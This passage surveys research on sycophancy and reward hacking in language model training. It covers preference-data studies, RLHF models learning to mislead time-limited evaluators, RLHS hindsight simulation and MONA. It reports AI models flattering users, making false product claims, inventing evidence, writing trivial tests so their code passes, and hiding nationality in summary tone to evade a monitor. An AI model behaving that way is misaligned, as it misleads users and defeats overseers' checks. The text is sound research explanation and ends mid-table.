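The first studies linked agreement with the user to both pretraining and human preferences. In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models a user's biography and opinions, followed by a question on which people disagree, and counted how often the model chose the answer that fitted the user's views. According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, the large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues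 found sycophancy in five AI assistants and examined whether people's preferences could explain it. According to Shapira and colleagues, the study's main result was that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Preference training could therefore increase sycophancy, but this result doesn't show that an assistant agrees with users more than its base model did.

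Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, made that comparison for three families of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. They used three tests:

- **Pushback.** The model answers a mathematical or medical question, and the user then objects with increasing force, ending with citations. The score is the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
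- **Opinion.** This is the test from Perez and colleagues, with questions on politics, philosophy and language research.
- **Social advice.** A judge model scores replies to personal questions for validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing.

Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
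|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
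| Social advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, so the effect seems to depend on the developer's data and methods. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect, adding 8 to 20 points on opinions and 27 to 35 on social advice. It also made models less likely to give in when users pushed back. The base models' scores are less reliable than the others because the researchers had to discard incoherent replies and, for social advice, prompt those models differently.

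The largest increase after fine-tuning was in OLMo 3, whose opinion score rose by 11.7 points in the final stage. That stage used RLVR, which trains models with a correctness reward rather than through people's preferences or imitation. This reward neither encourages nor discourages agreement with opinions.

These results don't rule out an effect of feedback. Fine-tuning data may include answers by assistants that had already been through preference training, and a model that imitates them could pick up the effects of that training. Preference pairs can pass on sycophancy in a similar way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined DPO training in which the chosen and rejected responses come from different models. Across 15 training runs, the ratio between the two source models' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic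 the trained model became. The study also found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high after RLVR. Yang and colleagues' increases of 2 to 4 points are much smaller, but they used different tests, and a score that starts at 80% can rise by at most 20 points.

Yao and colleagues argue that studies disagree partly because they count only changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how strongly the user's claim moves the model and also on how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They measured the two separately in 13 versions of open models, using multiple-choice questions. If $p_0$ is the probability of an option before the user's claim and $p$ its probability afterwards, then for the model's own answer $a$ and the user's suggestion $b$,

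$$\mathrm{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}, \qquad \mathrm{push} = \mathrm{gap}_0 - \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

The model can switch to $b$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A model that gives 70% to the right answer and 10% to a wrong one has a gap of 1.95. If the user suggests the wrong answer and the probabilities become 50% and 30%, the push is 1.44 and the model keeps its answer. The same push would change the answer of a model that started at 50% and 20%, a gap of 0.92. If sycophancy is measured by counting changed answers, only the second model appears sycophantic, although the push was the same for both.

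This measure revealed two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. This tendency comes from pretraining and is often sensible. Giving in to a user's objection appeared later, in post-training. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both had been equally certain. If the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they were sure of about as readily as those they were unsure of. An objection without a reason is poor evidence, so a model that weighed it properly would at least keep the answers it was surest of.

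### From biased comparisons to a changed policy

Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically when preference training will increase sycophancy. They start with evaluators comparing two responses to a user with a false belief, one that endorses the belief ($y_1$) and one that corrects it ($y_0$). The evaluators' bias is the average log-odds of choosing the endorsement:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right].$$

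If evaluators choose the endorsement 73% of the time in every such pair, $B$ is 1.

The reward model learns this bias as a difference in reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference between their rewards. If people's choices fit that model and there is enough data, the average reward for endorsing the belief exceeds the average reward for correcting it by $B$, which is one point here.

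A reward can favour corrections even when endorsements win most comparisons. Suppose 80% of endorsements are tactful and beat corrections 70% of the time, while the other 20% are crude flattery and win only 1% of the time. Endorsements then win 56% of all comparisons, but the heavy defeats outweigh the narrow victories, so $B$ is $-0.24$ and the reward favours corrections. When people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap can also differ in sign from $B$, unless the bias is large compared with the errors of fit.

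Reinforcement learning then turns the reward gap into a change in behaviour. Let $A$ be 1 for a response that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Under the reweighting formula, the trained policy's average of $A$ is the starting policy's average of $A e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z$, and $Z$ is the starting policy's average of $e^{\beta r}$. Subtracting the original average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A e^{\beta r}]}{Z} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(A, e^{\beta r})}{Z}.$$

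Training makes endorsements more common when the covariance is positive, meaning that endorsements tend to have above-average values of $e^{\beta r}$, and rarer when it is negative. Whether preference training increases sycophancy therefore depends on the preference data and on which responses the starting model produces.

If the starting policy endorses the false belief with probability $p$, the new probability is

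$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over endorsements and corrections. Let every endorsement earn one point more than every correction, with $\beta = 1$, so that $m_1/m_0 = 2.72$. A model that endorses the meal-delivery plan half the time before training will endorse it 73% of the time afterwards. One that endorses it 1% of the time will do so only about 2.7% of the time. The odds grow by the same factor in both cases, but the first model gains 23 points and the second fewer than two.

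Shapira and colleagues conclude that feedback training has almost nothing to amplify in a model that is sure of its facts. This holds only under mild optimization pressure, since with $\beta = 5$ and the same reward gap, the model that began at 1% would end at 60%.

Because the formula uses $e^{\beta r}$, a few outstanding responses can also reverse the result. Suppose every endorsement gets a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten get 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear and kind, gets 5. The average correction gets only 0.5, so weak training slightly favours endorsement. At $\beta = 0.2$, a model that starts out endorsing 50% of the time moves to 51%. At $\beta = 1$ it drops to 15%, because the best corrections now receive most of the total weight. Evaluators who strongly reward a well-made correction can therefore reduce sycophancy even if they dislike the average correction.

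### What evaluators reward

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a user's objection to the right answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses supporting the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them all with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the supportive responses scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of them.

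They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. One test used best-of-N sampling, in which a program samples several responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fewer on the other prompts. A Llama 3 model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from. The direction of these results supports the theory, but the size of the reward gap is less certain. The researchers used different instructions to obtain the two sets of responses, so the reward models may partly have preferred an encouraging style. Agreeing with the user is also not always an error, since one sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

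Evidence from human preference data is similarly mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, scored how far the chosen and rejected responses in three data sets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers made the choices, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

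Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that were true. For false claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer's choice of whom to ask could thus make a model more or less sycophantic about such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these data, so their results show which responses people preferred but not how a model trained on those preferences would respond.

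Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the misconception in it. Evaluators can also approve wrong work because they miss the errors, but that alone would not make them favour the user's side.

Written grading rubrics can introduce the same bias without any human votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on these rubrics and on paired rubrics that favoured the opposite values.

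After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% for a model trained on neutral instructions. For all 20 values, the model trained for the value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart, and the gap grew throughout training. Only the rubric differed between paired runs, so this is good causal evidence that a reward can teach agreement. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions.

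The theory fits a well-known case from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed this to training that put too much weight on short-term preference signals. A user who is told that a business plan is excellent can show approval immediately, but the plan's losses may take a year to appear. However, this is a company's account of one incident, and it includes no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without those signals, which would isolate their effect.

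### A penalty for agreement

If the reward pays for agreement, developers can subtract that payment. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy, on the condition that it endorses false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training produces it if the reward for each endorsement of a false belief falls by

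$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the example with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the penalty is one point. Endorsements and corrections then earn the same reward, and the model that started at 50% stays there instead of rising to 73%. The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any already present. This is a serious limitation because Yang and colleagues found so much agreement before preference training.

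The proof also assumes that developers know which prompts contain a false belief and have a reliable detector of agreement. Both are hard to get for plans. A detector could easily miss a reply that never calls the meal-delivery plan good but explains in detail how to launch it, and training would then make such replies more common. If developers can't tell flawed plans from sound ones, they may penalise agreement with both, and the model will learn to withhold approval from sound plans. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so developers would use a single value, which keeps average sycophancy from rising but could still let it rise on some prompts.

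Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who used a model's activations to detect agreement, subtracted a penalty for it from the reward, and got less sycophantic answers with best-of-N sampling. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### Judging personal conflicts

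Many people ask models whether they behaved well in a quarrel, a question that, unlike a factual one, has no answer key. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025 preprint; published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They measured how often a model explicitly endorsed the user's actions, excluding replies that took no clear position.

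In response to general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 47% higher, apparently in percentage points. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models on average cleared the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of 6,560 statements describing possible harm, deception or irresponsibility.

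The forum's verdict is informed opinion rather than fact, and it mostly reflects American norms. Still, voters and models read the same one-sided account, so the models had no extra information to justify their leniency. The study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether feedback caused the leniency. Yang and colleagues' test of social advice included posts from the same forum, and most of the increase in that test came before preference training.

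Two experiments examined how such advice affects people. In the first, 804 participants read about a conflict in which human readers had judged the main character to be in the wrong. They then read a response that either endorsed the character's behaviour or agreed with the human readers, and answered questions as if they were that character. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers adjusted the model to be either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

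| Effect of the sycophantic model, compared with the other | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Sycophantic advice thus changed users' own judgement. An exploratory analysis suggests this happened partly because the sycophantic responses mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed conflicts they had lived through.

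The second experiment is harder to interpret as a test of judgement, because no independent readers judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may well have been in the right. The comparison between two models also does not show how much the sycophantic one raised people's conviction and how much the other lowered it. Participants reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did afterwards.

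Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, but the quality ratings matter most for training. If a developer trained a model on such ratings, agreement would earn a higher reward and, according to the covariance formula, become more common. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model this way, but their participants showed the bias towards agreement that this effect requires.

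### Asking users, and testing their plans

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that "sycophancy" means insincere flattery meant to win favour, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the models' responses that way. They suggest neutral terms such as "agreeableness bias" for studies that involve no such human judgement.

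The objection is weak where the correct answer is known. The meal-delivery plan loses £2 on each meal whether or not its owner finds the model's praise insincere. Users' ratings would also be a poor standard here, since Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic responses as better. The objection is stronger for social advice. Yang and colleagues' test counts emotional validation and indirectness towards the sycophancy score, so part of the large increase after fine-tuning could come from models learning ordinary tact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reduce this problem by first deciding whether the user's claim deserves agreement. Their automatic grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 examples, but three of the paper's authors supplied those labels.

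None of these studies presents the same plan as belonging to different people, so the evidence on plans is indirect. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) has the closest design. It gives a model two sides of a dispute and swaps the labels "me" and "them" while keeping the rest of the text the same, and it also swaps the order of the two stories. Researchers can then calculate how often the model supports the same position when the labels change, and how often it switches positions to stay on the user's side. The same method would work for two competing business plans.

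Studies of factual claims suggest that a model's judgement of a plan would depend on whose plan it is. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's opinion swayed models, while the user's stated level of expertise had a negligible effect. It also set up a test that attributed the same opinion to a third person. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier research in which first-person claims produced more sycophancy than third-person ones. Models might therefore judge "my plan" more kindly than "her plan", although stating an opinion about a fact invites agreement more directly than saying a plan is one's own.

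Giving a model information about the owner can also make it agree more, without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a request written for that user. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. An assistant with stored information about its user may therefore judge the meal-delivery plan more leniently than it would without that information, so a fair test of ownership's effect would have to keep the profile the same.

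## Feedback given before the consequences are known

Evaluators who give foresight feedback on a plan are partly predicting how it will turn out, and they may base that prediction mainly on the advice they are rating. Bad advice can therefore earn a high reward even when the evaluator wants the best answer and has no opinion for the model to agree with.

### How a forecast becomes a reward

The argument that such feedback makes advice worse has three premises: evaluators reward responses they expect to turn out well, a response can raise this expectation without improving the outcome, and optimisation finds responses that do this and makes them more common.

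Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing for one model doesn't give its resolution. Buying it is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. A shopper who puts the chance of 8K at $b$ expects the purchase to be worth $b-(1-b)=2b-1$. Say the true chance is 30%. If the assistant writes that the listing doesn't give the resolution, the shopper's belief stays near 30%, buying looks worth −0.4, and the shopper doesn't buy. If the assistant writes "this model offers stunning 8K", the belief might rise to 90%. Buying then looks worth 0.8, so the shopper rates the advice highly, buys the television and loses 0.4 on average.

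Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the two quantities generally. In simplified notation, they are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(y)=\sum_s b(s\mid y)\,U(s,y),\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(y)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,y).$$

Here $y$ is the response, $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $U(s,y)$ is how well the person fares in that state after acting on the response. The foresight value weights each state by $b(s\mid y)$, the person's belief after reading the response. The hindsight value weights it by $P(s)$, a probability from a simulator that isn't given the response. For the "stunning 8K" reply, the foresight value is 0.8 and the hindsight value is −0.4, if the simulator is accurate. The reply persuades the shopper to buy, which affects $U$ in both formulas, but it affects the probabilities only in the foresight value.

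The argument doesn't apply when an evaluator can look up the resolution, because they will mark the false claim down. Training also can't make false claims common if the starting model never writes them, and is unlikely to if accurate answers are just as convincing. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often feedback teaches a model to make such claims.

### Three minutes to check an answer

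*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied evaluators who had too little time to check everything. The models had 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's. But the researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning, and the evaluators didn't know which version had written an answer.

One task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from readers with no time limit. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. An average of 34 tests per problem determined whether a program was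 correct.

For the reading task, the team trained one reward model on people's assessments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. The team had too few human assessments of programs to train a reward model for APPS. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the team imitated them by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

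| Task and reward | Change in approval of all answers | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, assessments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators approved them more often. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 and 23.5 percentage points on QuALITY and by 18.3 on APPS. These rates cover only the questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions they failed can't explain the rise. With the first reward, evaluators did worse after training than they would have by guessing at random.

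Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors either. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both the original and trained models, and they spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs than the original's. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward used in training, made more mistakes when judging the trained model.

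Wen and colleagues also read the evaluators' explanations. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its argument could switch from one answer to the other. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answer and supported it with plausible statistics. The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, an evaluator could easily see the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but not in the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

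When the team instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' answers improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the mismatch between the reward and correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The size of the effect depends on how little the evaluators could check. Few people can read several thousand words in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The people whose assessments trained the first reward model had no time limit, but the experiment doesn't show how often people without one would have approved the wrong answers. The programming reward was a weak automatic check, so the APPS result shows the risk of rewarding correctness with too few tests as much as the risk of rewarding human approval.

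The study measured the evaluators' judgement. It is unclear whether the model could tell that its own answers were wrong. The researchers tried to detect wrong programs from the model's activations. Their method had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model in this study. This model may have had no internal sign that its programs were faulty, or the method may have tested for the wrong one.

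### The same advice after delivery

More time wouldn't help the shopper, because nothing in the shop gives the television's resolution. Liang and colleagues studied this problem in a simulated marketplace with ten kinds of product. In each conversation, the chatbot sees a table listing the prices and eight features of three products, with some features marked as unspecified. The shopper has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the table. The shopper's utility is −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough gives 0.67.

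Suppose that none of the three televisions has 8K. The ratings in this example are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot's reply | Shopper's decision | Rating before delivery | Rating after delivery | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A has 8K | Buys option A | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| None of the three has 8K | Buys nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the chatbot makes the false claim 10% of the time at first. With these ratings as rewards and $\beta=1$, the reweighting formula raises that to 45% if the shopper rates the advice before delivery and lowers it to 1.5% if the shopper rates it afterwards. Liang and colleagues report a similar pair of replies from their trained models. When none of the three options had 8K, the model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the model trained with hindsight correctly told the shopper that none did.

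It would be slow, and sometimes unethical, to let real people suffer bad advice so that they could rate it afterwards. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates the consequences instead:

1. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A second language model, acting as the simulator, works out whether the purchase meets the shopper's requirement.
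3. An evaluator sees this outcome and compares the conversation with another one.
4. Developers train the chatbot on these comparisons with PPO or DPO.

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B served as the shopper, the simulator and the evaluator, and provided 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The ordinary method also used this model's preferences, but collected them straight after the conversation. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to a range of −1 to 1.

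| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. The same happened with Llama-3-8B when it recommended restaurants and courses. PPO, which scores new responses throughout training, did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it searches more widely and so finds more ways to please users without helping them.

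Training on shopping advice also changed Llama-3-8B's scores on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains fabricated information. On question-answering items, the model was right 57% of the time before this training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight feedback. On summaries the figures were 58%, 51% and 60%, while on dialogues immediate feedback lowered accuracy by only one point. These results directly measure how training changed the model's ability to recognise errors, but guessing would score about 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, so the model had little of this ability even before training.

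The researchers gave each of 200 participants a shopping requirement. Half used a Llama-3-8B model trained by DPO on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and chose whether to keep or return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
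|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings of the first model fell by more than a point once buyers knew the outcome, which supports the premise that the earlier ratings depended on what people expected. The two models received similar immediate ratings, but these correlated clearly with utility for the model trained on hindsight and not detectably for the other.

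The participants were role-playing with no money at stake, and they read replies prepared in advance. All the training feedback came from a language model, so the study shows what happens when a simulated shopper's forecasts become the reward. Real shoppers might be easier or harder to fool than the simulated one.

### When the simulator is wrong

Replacing a person's forecast with a simulation introduces the simulator's mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot writes, as long as the simulator isn't given the conversation. A chatbot can persuade a shopper that a television has 8K without changing the television's features in the simulation, so exaggeration no longer earns a reward.

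They tested this by using Llama-2-7B, the model they were training, as its own simulator in place of the 70-billion-parameter model. With PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 that followed immediate feedback. A fairly inaccurate simulator can therefore be much better than none. But this outcome was easy to simulate, because it mostly required comparing a product with a stated requirement. The experiment didn't test outcomes that are much harder to simulate, such as whether a business will still be profitable in three years.

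Their answer also works better for random errors than for systematic ones. If the simulator gets one purchase in five wrong at random, a good recommendation still turns out well four times in five and a bad one only once in five, so training favours the good one. If the simulator instead always treats one brand's 4K televisions as 8K, the chatbot can't change that error with its wording, but it can earn a reward by recommending the brand.

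A simulation may also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees $N$ further steps, the later consequences can change the difference in value between two courses of action by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each further step, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when the evaluator sees no further steps, 1.1 after 20 and 0.05 after 50. The proof concerns consequences that the evaluator sees correctly, so a longer simulation doesn't help if its extra steps are wrong.

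### Approving one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately keep foresight feedback because they worry about agents that earn a high reward by arranging the evidence it depends on. For example, an agent could write a weak check for a database migration in one step, then carry out a faulty migration that passes it. They call this multi-step reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in an undesired way through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone.

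Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. In state $s_i$, it favours the action $a_i$ with the largest value of

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the sum over later steps and favours the action with the largest value of

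$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without observing what happens next. The agent can still carry out long plans, but all the foresight in its training comes from the overseer.

Suppose an administrator scores a thorough migration check 0.9 and a weak one 0.8, because the weak one looks slightly incomplete. The migration then earns 0.5 on average under the thorough check and 1 under the weak one. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting adds these rewards to the administrator's scores, so it favours the weak check, with a total of 1.8 against 1.4. MONA compares only the administrator's scores, so it favours the thorough check even if the administrator never suspects a trick.

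Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much. A language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not instructed to grade how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its code passed them and earned a high reward, but did badly on separate, good-quality tests. The MONA agent earned a lower reward during training but did better on the separate tests.

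In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than cash flow alone would allow, with almost no penalties, because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as very low, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had little money left over. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

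In the third, a simple grid world, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for every other step. A camera ended the task when it saw a block go in. The agent could score twice if it first pushed one block in front of the camera, and the second point was worth the detour unless it took about 100 extra steps. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in a single block as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, there was an intermediate distance at which agents performed well without blocking the camera.

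These experiments compare two ways of training from the same starting model, and they show clearly that crediting later rewards to earlier steps can cause the problem. They provide less evidence about how well approval works. In a conversation with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan pointed out that a grader judging only correctness would give trivial and thorough tests the same score, so MONA would not favour the thorough ones. Lindner thought the grading model had probably favoured fuller tests without being told to, as a human might, and said the team had not tried a grader that judged only correctness. He also accepted that with stronger training, the loan agent might learn to use accidental traces of nationality in its own summaries.

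### The cost of plans people can follow

A MONA agent will almost always earn less of the reward that developers measure than an ordinary agent, because it doesn't optimise the total. Where that reward was faulty, as in the programming task, the MONA agent did better work. It does worse work when the reward is accurate and a good plan looks bad in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game at first looked like a blunder to experts, and training that depended on their approval would have been unlikely to produce it.

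Filan thinks the move is a poor example, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He thinks the harder cases are openings whose merit appears only about ten moves later. Lindner expects MONA to produce agents that are better than their overseers, since people can recognise many good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. Neither had an experiment showing how much better the agents would be, but Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur.

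In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, and to watch for reward hacking instead. They intended MONA for later agents that hack rewards in ways people can no longer detect.

### Hindsight or approval

MONA and RLHS treat consequences in opposite ways because they address different failures. Farquhar and colleagues regard flattery and false claims in a single reply as single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent because an agent still gains from making its next step look better than it is. Lindner told Filan that ordinary RLHF is already close to MONA, because developers usually train a model on one response at a time and evaluators judge each response without seeing its result. Wen and colleagues measured a rise in wrong answers that evaluators approved, which, if Lindner is right, indicates how much can go wrong within one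 step.

Hindsight feedback reduces that problem but can bring back multi-step tricks. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and based approval on the result. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to the tone and made better decisions. The researchers therefore recommend foresight feedback for very capable agents, with other methods for tricks inside a single step.

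There are also positions in between. Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval from roughly the safest to the least safe. The middle column shows how each applies to the database migration.

| Source of approval | What the administrator does | How a bad step could still gain approval |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts finishing the task personally | Asks whether she could complete the migration from here | She misjudges her own next steps |
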